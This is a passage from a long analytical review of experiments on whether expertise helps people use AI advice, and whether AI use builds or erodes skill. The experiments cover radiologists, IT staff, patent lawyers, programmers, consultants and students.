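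To measure calibration, the researchers compared how confident people were with how often they were right. Someone who gives a face a 20% chance of being over 21 is 80% confident that it isn't. Suppose a participant gives four faces chances of 90%, 70%, 20% and 60%. Her confidence is 90%, 70%, 80% and 60%, or 75% on average. If three of her four answers are right, her accuracy is also 75% and she is perfectly calibrated. If only two are right, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

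Because this measure uses averages, someone who is too sure about hard faces and not sure enough about easy ones can look well calibrated. Another measure gave similar results, however. Almost 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by about 11 points.

People working without AI were right 65.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points on average. The table, which I calculated from the researchers' main estimates, shows how the gain varied. Ability means accuracy on the photographs without AI, and "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average.

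| Gain from AI, in percentage points | Low calibration | High calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| High ability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Among participants who judged their own ability equally accurately, the weaker ones gained more from AI, which is the levelling effect. At a given level of ability, participants gained more if they judged that ability more accurately. Overconfident participants lost most by overruling the AI when it was right, and underconfident participants lost most by following it when it was wrong. Copying the AI's answer every time would have improved the results of 68% of the participants who had AI.

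The novice in the screening example lost money only because he overrated his own screening. Caplin and colleagues show that this kind of misjudgment is common and reduces what people gain from AI. But even strong participants with poor calibration improved on average, so the study doesn't show that misjudgment turns the gain into a loss.

Miscalibration also limits how much AI narrows the accuracy gap between people. Caplin and colleagues compared participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles and found that AI reduced the gap from 5.8 points to 3.9, or by 34%. They calculate that AI would have reduced it to 2.3 points, or by 61%, if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Calibration made almost no difference to the gap without AI, but it mattered with AI because the weakest participants, who had the most to gain from advice, were also among the worst calibrated.

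The researchers calculated the 61% rather than testing it by randomly making some people better calibrated. People who know their limits may differ in other ways, such as paying more attention, although controlling for scores on a reasoning test hardly changed the result. Guessing ages also takes no training, so "ability" here is more like a knack than domain expertise.

### IT support staff with more and less experience

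In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury (2022) worked with a large Indian technology company to test 153 of its IT support staff, whose expertise came from years of work. The staff deal with help tickets, such as a request from someone who can't log in, and usually have to find the right instructions among more than 7,000 sets. A new tool listed the most likely instructions and carried out whichever set the worker chose. Its first recommendation was right about 90% of the time, but the staff did not know this.

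In a four-hour session, most people had four tickets to resolve by hand and nearly identical versions of those four to resolve with the tool. Overall, they resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool's effect varied greatly with experience. The last column of the table excludes any ticket that the person had already handled by the other method.

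| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect, first encounters only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points | −29 points |
| 4–6 | +16 points | −1 point |
| 7–9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| 10 or more | −5 points | +5 points |

Allen and Choudhury conclude that workers with moderate experience gain most. Experience makes people better at judging an algorithm's output but also more averse to accepting it. They theorize that the improvement in judgment levels off over a career while the aversion keeps growing. The results support this for people with seven to nine years' experience. The gain for those with four to six years disappears in the last column, so it is uncertain where the peak begins.

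The least experienced staff did worse with the tool than without it, as the harsh version of the claim predicts, but more because they rejected good suggestions than because they acted on false positives. They often gave up on a ticket even though the right instructions were on the list. The tickets they gave up on took their colleagues about nine minutes longer than the ones they attempted, so the inexperienced staff were probably struggling to understand the problem.

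The most experienced staff also gave up on many tickets, but these were no harder than the ones they attempted. They tended to do better than less experienced colleagues on the tickets they attempted, though the evidence is borderline. In interviews, they said they felt responsible for any damage. One asked what would happen if running the instructions brought down a key server, and added, "An inexperienced employee will never think like that."

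Senior workers' caution about AI suggestions may be more reasonable than it appears from the results. The experiment counted resolved tickets but not avoided crashes. A senior worker who would have to explain a crash to the whole company has more to lose from a wrong suggestion than a junior one, and should demand stronger evidence before accepting it.

### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

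The company's tool gave workers little explanation and no indication of how reliable it was. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave experts much more information. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, explained to them how the AI worked and how it had performed, and showed them fifty example cases. Each radiologist assessed some cases with the AI's predictions and some without. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

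The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own assessments would have done better than 86% of the radiologists. Access to the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their errors by 4%.

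Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explain this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own assessment, and they treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

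Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises her estimate to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 50%, which is nine times the original odds. If that estimate is based only on the same shadow, it adds nothing to what she knows, and she should stay at 50%. If she mistakenly treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies her own odds by nine and reaches 90%.

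Now suppose she also gives the AI's evidence half the weight she gives her own. Half weight means multiplying her odds by the square root of nine, so they rise to 3 to 1 and her estimate rises to 75%. Her estimate still moves too far towards the AI's, even though she gives the AI's evidence too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues show that giving good evidence too little weight can't do harm by itself, because the person still moves in the right direction. But double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without AI. They calculate that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it.

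To judge an AI suggestion well, a radiologist needs to know how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence she has already seen. She can't learn the second from years of reading X-rays or from the AI's prediction, which is a single probability. This is a problem for the idea that experts gain most because they can judge a suggestion.

### Whether experience predicts who benefits

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines who gained from AI, using data on 140 radiologists from the same research. It measures errors on a 100-point scale across 15 possible X-ray findings. The effect of AI on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

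Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would improve. When the researchers combined all three into one prediction, the half of radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09. Skill without AI didn't reliably predict the gain either, though the best radiologists without AI were generally still the best with it.

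As in the consulting experiment, people who do badly by chance usually do better the next time, with or without AI. To keep this from distorting their results, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain from AI on another. When they deliberately skipped this step, they reached the opposite conclusion about skill, finding a strong but false pattern in which weaker radiologists gained more. Chance is much less of a problem for the study of faces, which measured ability on separate photographs and had a group without AI.

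The AI's errors mattered more than the radiologists' characteristics. When a prediction was within 20 points of the right answer, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, it increased them by 17 points. False alarms, where the prediction was too high, did more harm than missed conditions, and the radiologists often failed to recognise them as false. A prediction that was 40 to 60 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 5 points, while one that was too low by the same amount reduced it by 2. Perhaps radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, so a low prediction moved them closer to the right answer.

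Other studies of medical imaging are inconsistent on whether junior or senior clinicians gain more from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of research on three-dimensional breast scans, found no significant improvement from AI for either group. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 experiment, radiologists with little experience improved most, but the overall rise in accuracy, from 75% to 78%, could have been due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review, found that junior clinicians with AI were still less accurate than senior ones with AI after adjusting for the type of scan. This shows that AI doesn't fully replace experience, but it doesn't show which group gained more.

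### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The clearest evidence that expertise protects people from false positives comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

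| Radiologists | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but even they got most of these mammograms wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. The experiment compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how accurate each group would have been without any suggestions, or which group gained most from the system.

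These figures also show that expertise adds less when the AI's precision is higher. With 28 of 40 suggestions right, as in the experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If 95% of the suggestions had been right and nobody had behaved differently, the figures would have been 80% and 77%. In practice, people would probably trust a better system more, and might then miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

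### Catching bad advice and rejecting good advice

Someone who rejects more AI suggestions will catch more bad ones, even without being any better at telling good from bad, but will also reject more good ones. This matters for the claim that experts gain most from AI, because people who make it usually have over-reliance in mind, where novices accept bad suggestions that experts spot.

Suppose an expert accepts 85% of good suggestions and 45% of bad ones, while a novice accepts 95% of the good and 80% of the bad. If 60 of 100 suggestions are good, the expert makes 27 mistakes, rejecting 9 good suggestions and accepting 18 bad ones. The novice makes 35. If 90 are good, the expert makes 18 mistakes and the novice 12.5. The expert is better at telling good from bad, but she is too suspicious of a tool that is usually right. With these numbers, the novice makes fewer mistakes once more than about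 78% of suggestions are good.

Rejecting a good suggestion isn't always harmful. A radiologist who ignores the AI and reaches the same diagnosis loses at most some time. Overruling the tool does the most harm when it is more accurate than the person, as it was for most of the judges who overrode risk scores in bail cases.

Expertise doesn't have to lead to under-reliance. The very experienced mammogram readers did as well as the others when the AI was right, so they caught more of its mistakes without rejecting more good advice. The most experienced IT staff did reject good advice, and it seems this was partly because they were responsible for the outcome. This complicates a common proposal for reducing over-reliance, which is to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. Dratsch suggested this, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). It might help an inexperienced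 radiologist who follows every suggestion, but it could make things worse for people who already reject too many.

### Rejecting advice to look confident

People may also turn down advice they believe is good because of how accepting it would look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), an economist hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They answered first, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results, and the best 30% would get an offer to do the job again for double the pay.

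For some randomly chosen freelancers, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be on the same task.

Freelancers whose switching was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those whose switching was private. They were also less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%) and no more selective about which advice they accepted. They spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling freelancers that the specialist already knew about their good record didn't remove the effect.

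Almog also let the freelancers choose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had relied on AI. They had reason to worry about how that reliance would look. When Almog later had returning freelancers evaluate one another, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on choosing accurate people.

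The effect was similar at all levels of experience on the platform, so the experiment doesn't show that it affects experts more. But professionals whose reputation depends on their judgment presumably have more to lose by appearing to let software decide. Rejecting good advice may be sensible for them even when it is bad for the employer or the patient, much as skipping checks was sensible for the worker in the delegation model.

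### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In all these experiments, the AI received the case directly and the person saw its answer. With a chatbot, the user has to describe the problem and then find the useful part of the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what the cause might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any sources they liked.

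When given the full description directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using them did so in fewer than 35% of cases. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next 56% of the time, while their users were right less than 45% of the time. People with a chatbot did no better on either question than people without one. Users often left out symptoms that mattered, and when the chatbot did mention the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer.

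A good tool doesn't necessarily help novices. The users in this experiment had very good advice available, but most of them failed to get it or to recognise it. Domain expertise would probably have helped with both, since a nurse knows which symptoms to report. But no medical professionals took part, so the experiment can't show whether they would have gained more. Part of the loss also comes from the chatbot's design, because a chatbot that asked better questions would depend less on what its users knew.

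### People and AI together against the better of the two

The radiologists and the chatbot users both did worse with AI than the AI did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how common this is by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library.

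On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The marketing site Martech Zone puts the difference at 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small, but wrongly describes the combination as worse than either alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 80% and the two together 77%, the combination is worse than the AI alone but 7 percentage points better than the doctor alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI generally did better than people without it.

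Combinations of people and AI did best when the people were better than the AI at the task, according to MIT Sloan. Someone who is better than the AI can presumably tell more often when it is wrong, while someone who is worse will often overrule it when it is right. This supports part of the claim about expertise, but it concerns skill relative to the AI, not to other people. The most skilled person in a department may still be worse than the AI, and fewer people will be better than it as it improves.

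MIT Sloan (2024) reported that combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions, such as classifying an image, but showed more promise on creative work. People who are writing or designing something can keep the good parts of a suggestion and rework the rest, whereas a person choosing between two diagnoses has to accept one and reject the other.

People and AI can have complementary knowledge even when a person fails to combine it well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. The researchers combined answers from several sources, which is easier than having one person decide when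 to trust one AI system.

### How closely these tasks resemble real work

Participants in these experiments had little to lose from mistakes. People guessing ages, for example, risked at most a $5 bonus. But low stakes don't seem to explain the radiologists' results. The radiologists in the experiment were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

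A more serious difference is that participants have to answer on the spot, whereas a chemist who is unsure about a suggestion can run a cheap preliminary test, ask a colleague or leave it for next year. The experiments measure how well people judge a suggestion at first sight, which is only part of screening. They also present one case at a time, so nobody has to choose the three best candidates from a list of a hundred. In real work, experts might do relatively better because they can decide which questions to investigate, or relatively worse because they are busier and have more to lose from being blamed.

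Researchers also need tasks with known answers, and AI tends to be strongest on those because it can learn from past examples. No such answers exist for a new business idea or an unexplored gene. An expert's own knowledge may then be worth more, as the clinical history was to the radiologists, but an expert who is wrong may also take much longer to find out.

None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model. The X-ray algorithm dates from 2019, the age-guessing model from 2018 and GPT-4o from 2024. With more accurate systems, under-reliance would do more harm, and experts would have fewer bad suggestions to catch. Current models can also explain a recommendation and answer questions about it, while the X-ray algorithm gave only a probability. An explanation might show a radiologist that the AI's recommendation is based on a shadow she has already seen. It might also make a wrong answer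 more convincing, as GPT-4's polished prose did for the consultants.

Finally, the experiments were short and gave participants little chance to learn. The IT staff had four hours with their new tool, and the people guessing ages never found out which faces they got wrong. Workers who use the same system for months may discover where it fails, if someone tells them how their decisions turned out.

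## Experiments on learning to judge AI output

Novices who screen AI suggestions poorly at first could learn which kinds tend to be wrong after seeing hundreds a month, and their losses would then be temporary. But people also learn a subject by doing its routine work, and if AI takes over that work, they may never learn enough to check the results. To find out which happens, researchers let some people use AI, then take it away and compare them with people who worked without it.

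### Three months with patent lawyers

David Autor, who had praised the withdrawn preprint, has since run a trial of this kind with Rodchenko and colleagues. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms that regularly work for Google. The claims in a patent define what the owner can stop others from copying, so a careless word can give away part of the protection. Lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" "patent profanity" because they can narrow a claim unnecessarily.

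Within each firm, the researchers randomly gave about two thirds of the lawyers a writing assistant from Google Labs. It could rewrite passages, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of different readers and look for inconsistencies. The other lawyers kept their usual legal software and had no generative AI writing tool. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two tests. After 10 days, everyone received the main claim for an invention, with figures and notes, and wrote five to seven further claims and a description. After 90 days, they did a harder task of the same kind.

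They also redlined, or marked up, a draft patent, and this time nobody was allowed to use AI. An AI system had written the draft, which contained many errors of substance and style, so the task comes close to measuring how well someone screens AI output. Patent attorneys at another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

The table shows the results, with headcounts from Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum. Seniors are lawyers with at least seven years' experience.

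| Test | Lawyers without the assistant | Lawyers with it | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days, AI allowed | 35 | 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Drafting after 90 days, AI allowed | 31 | 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Redlining without AI, seniors | 22 | 45 | +0.45 SD |
| Redlining without AI, juniors | 7 | 17 | No average gain |

The assistant improved drafts mainly by preventing weak ones. While they had it, juniors seemed to gain more than seniors, as the levelling effect predicts, although the difference could be chance. When both groups worked without it, seniors showed the larger gain from having used it. Seniors who had used it for three months found more to correct, or made better corrections, than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it got far fewer middling scores than juniors who hadn't, and more poor and good scores, but no more top scores.

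### Why seniors may have learned more

Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*). He thought only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could use the assistant to improve their skills. Presumably a senior lawyer compares a suggested claim with the one she would have written and learns something when they differ, while a junior may have nothing to compare it with. The researchers suggest that the assistant helped some juniors build their skills and supported others' work without doing so, but the trial couldn't show what distinguished the two groups.

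Another possible explanation is that lawyers who had spent three months correcting one AI system's prose learned only what AI prose gets wrong. The test draft was also written by AI, and they might do no better with a colleague's draft. That would still count as learning to screen AI, but the skill would be narrower than legal judgment and might go out of date with the next model. A second redlining task with a human-written draft would help distinguish the two explanations.

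The pattern also resembles the model in which a workforce splits into a skilled and an unskilled group, but the split in that model comes from differences in effort, which test scores don't measure.

### How much the trial can bear

The result for juniors depends on comparing 17 people with seven. With groups that small, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.9 SD, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did without the trial detecting it. The wider spread of the juniors' scores is just as uncertain, because seven people are too few to establish what a normal spread looks like.

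The same rough calculation gives the seniors' gain a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, slightly larger than the gain. An analysis that allows for differences between firms should be more precise. Even so, the trial provides much better evidence that AI improved drafts than that seniors learned and juniors didn't. The graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59 between two people's scores for the same work.

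In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a plan for up to 350 participants to redline drafts at the start and again three months later. Instead, 133 lawyers started, 91 finished, and they redlined a draft only at the end. The dropout rate was almost the same with and without the assistant (31% and 33%), so dropouts are less likely to have caused the difference. But without an earlier redlining score, nobody can check whether the seven juniors in the comparison group happened to be unusually good.

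Google supplied the assistant, paid for the study and employed six of the seven authors, and Autor is a visiting fellow there. The finding about juniors doesn't help promote the assistant, so the funding probably didn't shape that result. The lawyers also used only one tool, an unreleased one that Google updated several times during the trial, and this may matter more than the funding.

### Developers learning something new

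The lawyers all knew how to draft a patent before they got the assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write complete and correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

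The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations), a gap Shen and Tamkin describe as 17%. They weren't significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to reject bad AI code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. General experience didn't obviously protect AI users from scoring lower, and even a programmer with ten years of experience was still a beginner at Trio.

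How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
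| Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked the assistant repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which puts the group without AI at roughly two thirds. So the people who asked about concepts or wanted explanations did about as well as those without AI, and only the two in the first row did clearly better. Those two let the assistant write the code, as did the four who pasted it in, but then asked it questions about what it had written.

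The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they have. The table is therefore a reason to test a rule such as "ask for an explanation before you accept the code", but it doesn't show that the rule would work.

Shen and Tamkin also found a problem that could affect other studies. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after an explicit warning. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. The patent lawyers had strong professional reasons to follow instructions, but a test "without AI" measures unaided skill only if participants don't use AI.

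*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 paper, also found a loss, in a larger experiment on simpler material. In it, 585 people solved fraction problems, and those with AI did better while they had it. After the researchers removed it, they solved 71% of the problems, fewer than the others did. They also skipped 10% of the problems, although the difference in skipping between the groups wasn't significant overall.

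### Consultants who did data science for a day

Most people use AI at work to get a job done, without planning to learn from it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist. The consultants had to clean data with Python, answer statistics questions and build a model to predict football results. More than 60% of them had never coded or knew only the basics.

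About half the consultants had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The others learned to use websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person did two of the three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. On scores measured relative to the average data scientist's, the consultants with AI were 49 percentage points ahead of the others in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

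Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Both groups had just spent up to three hours on data science and may have learned something, so the result doesn't show that the consultants retained nothing, as is usually claimed. The AI users produced much better work but, as far as five questions can show, learned neither more nor less than the other group. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, in contrast, learned less when they used AI.

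An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a more worrying result about the consultants' judgment of the AI. Before and after the tasks, they estimated the chance that GPT-4 could solve various problems. The two groups were about equally confident beforehand. Afterwards, on four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses, the consultants who had used it put its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

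These consultants had been working on tasks that GPT-4 got wrong without human help. Yet using it made them more optimistic about things it does badly. Perhaps they remembered how much it had helped and generalised from that. The survey didn't ask about the tasks they had done, and noughts and crosses has little to do with cleaning data, so they may still have learned where GPT-4 fails at their own tasks.

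### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides good contrary evidence from a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open, while the other could use only Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Supervisors watched both groups.

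Students with access to AI scored 63% on a test taken without it straight afterwards, while the others scored 56%, a difference of 0.27 SD. About a third of those with access never used their ChatGPT account, so the gain among those who did was probably larger. On a new test a week later, the group with access was still 5.1 points ahead, about three quarters of the original 6.7-point lead. Their second essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

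Students with access to AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and looking things up. ChatGPT's explanations may have helped too, since explaining concepts was its most common use. Contractor and Reyes classified about half the users as working with the AI and a third as having it do the work. A week later, the first group had kept its gains on the knowledge test. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but that advantage was gone by the second session.

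The gains also tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission scores. This fits the patent trial, in which people who knew more learned more, but Contractor and Reyes present the pattern as a tendency rather than a firm result.

The results for students and programmers may differ because the two groups had to learn different things. An explanation of carbon capture gives a student much of what a test on the topic requires. People learn to debug by getting stuck, and the assistant prevented most of that. Contractor and Reyes also compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, later unaided performance rose by 0.18 SD, but the effect varied with the AI's role. Secondary-school students who practised mathematics with plain GPT-4 solved more problems but then did 0.19 SD worse in an exam. Gains were more common when the AI acted as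 a coach, including one of 0.34 SD from a tutor based on the course textbook.

None of these students had to decide whether an AI answer was right. They learned more about a subject, which should make them better at screening AI answers later, but the experiments did not test this.

People may also lose skills they already have. Scientific American reports on doctors in Poland who perform endoscopies, and describes how quickly AI tools can erode such skills. Contractor and Reyes more cautiously call the results "consistent with deskilling". If these doctors did get worse at working unaided, long experience doesn't reliably protect people, and the seniors in the patent trial may have been lucky in their task or tool.

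### Feedback and calibration

If use alone doesn't reliably teach people to judge AI, they may need to find out how their decisions turn out. Suppose the novice chemist from the screening example, whose selected compounds are good about 12% of the time, thinks the figure is 30%. After 20 tests he expects six successes and gets two or three. If the figure were 30%, he would get two or fewer less than 4% of the time, so 20 results should make him doubt his judgment. If each result takes a day, he has all 20 within a month, but a company choosing drug targets might wait decades for that many.

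Ordinary feedback also covers only the suggestions that people accept. The expert whose tool has improved to 50% precision rejects 55 of 100 compounds, including 10 good ones. She won't find out unless somebody tests some of her rejects. A random sample of ten would contain about two good compounds on average, enough to suggest that she is rejecting too many. Bail judges similarly can't see how the people they detain would have behaved if released.

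This is arithmetic, and it assumes that people draw the right conclusion from their results. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues more broadly for feedback, saying that today's senior professionals became experts by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. This is also an argument rather than a measurement, though the evidence that programmers learned from their own errors supports it.

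The best available evidence on calibration training is also a calculation, an estimate from the age-guessing experiment that AI would narrow the gap between people nearly twice as much if everyone were perfectly calibrated. No training achieves that, so the real benefit would be smaller. Training people to use the tool is different, and its results here have been poor. Consultants with GPT-4 did no better on the hard brand-choice task after a short training, and possibly did worse. After training and practice, those in the data science trial overestimated what GPT-4 could do.

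Paying people to be accurate has a measurable but limited effect. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises experiments in which the AI's advice was almost always wrong by design, so the sensible response was often to withhold judgment. People did so 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when the advice appeared automatically. Payment for accuracy made people more accurate and more willing to withhold judgment, but it helped by a similar amount with and without AI, so it didn't remove the AI's influence. Most real tools are not wrong this often, and nobody knows whether the effect would be as large with a good one.

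### Confidence scores and explanations

Software can also show how confident the AI is in each prediction. Users should check a prediction more carefully at 55% confidence than at 95%, if those figures match how often the AI is right. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had this information, but it didn't make them more accurate on average, because the AI's low-confidence predictions did about as much harm as its high-confidence ones did good. One response is to hide the low-confidence predictions.

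In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people do better when an AI explains its answers, so that they can check its reasoning too. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help could make them more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

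Whether that does harm depends on the tool's precision. The sceptical expert in the last section accepted 85% of good suggestions and 45% of bad ones. Suppose explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. If 60 of every 100 suggestions are good, her mistakes rise from 27 to 30, but if 90 are good, they fall from 18 to 15. An explanation that merely persuades helps someone who trusts a good tool too little and harms a novice using a bad one.

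The 2021 explanations were much simpler than those a current chatbot can give, and participants couldn't ask questions about them. The two programmers who did best on Shen and Tamkin's quiz did ask questions, which suggests that an explanation a person requests may work differently from one given unprompted.

### Choosing when to show a recommendation

An assistant could also compensate for its user's mistakes. It would flag doubtful X-rays for a radiologist who tends to miss fractures, but only clear fractures for one who sees fractures that aren't there. Developers would need each user's track record, because years of experience and specialisation didn't predict which radiologists gained from AI. A user who realises that the assistant flags too much may start to discount it, and the correction would then stop working.

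McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, focus on how a recommendation changes a decision rather than how accurate it is. A correct recommendation doesn't help someone who would have made the right choice anyway, but a wrong one may lead her to a worse choice.

Suppose a recruiter assesses 100 applicants. Sixty are straightforward, and she judges 90% of them correctly on her own. The other 40 have unusual careers, and she gets only 40% of those right. An AI system assesses 80% of each group correctly, and she follows its recommendation whenever she sees it. Alone, she makes 70 correct decisions. If she always sees the recommendation, she makes 80. If she sees it only for the unusual applicants, she makes 86, more than she or the AI would get right alone.

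McLaughlin and Spiess compared ways of giving recommendations in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and they argue that their approach helps to explain why some worked better than others. To use this approach, a real firm would have to know in advance where its recruiter goes wrong, which requires past decisions with known outcomes. If the recruiter knows that the system makes recommendations only when she is likely to err, she might also take less care over the applicants for whom it makes none.

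If the recruiter follows the AI on every unusual applicant, she also gets no practice at judging the group she most needs to understand, and she will never become able to tell which 20% the AI has wrong. *The Capability Transfer* describes the same conflict in general terms: when advice is usually right, following it makes sense every time but removes the practice that builds expertise. The firm could hold back the recommendation on a few of the unusual applicants until she has made up her own mind. At the rates above, the firm would make 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average for each applicant she then decided on alone, which it could weigh against what she learns.
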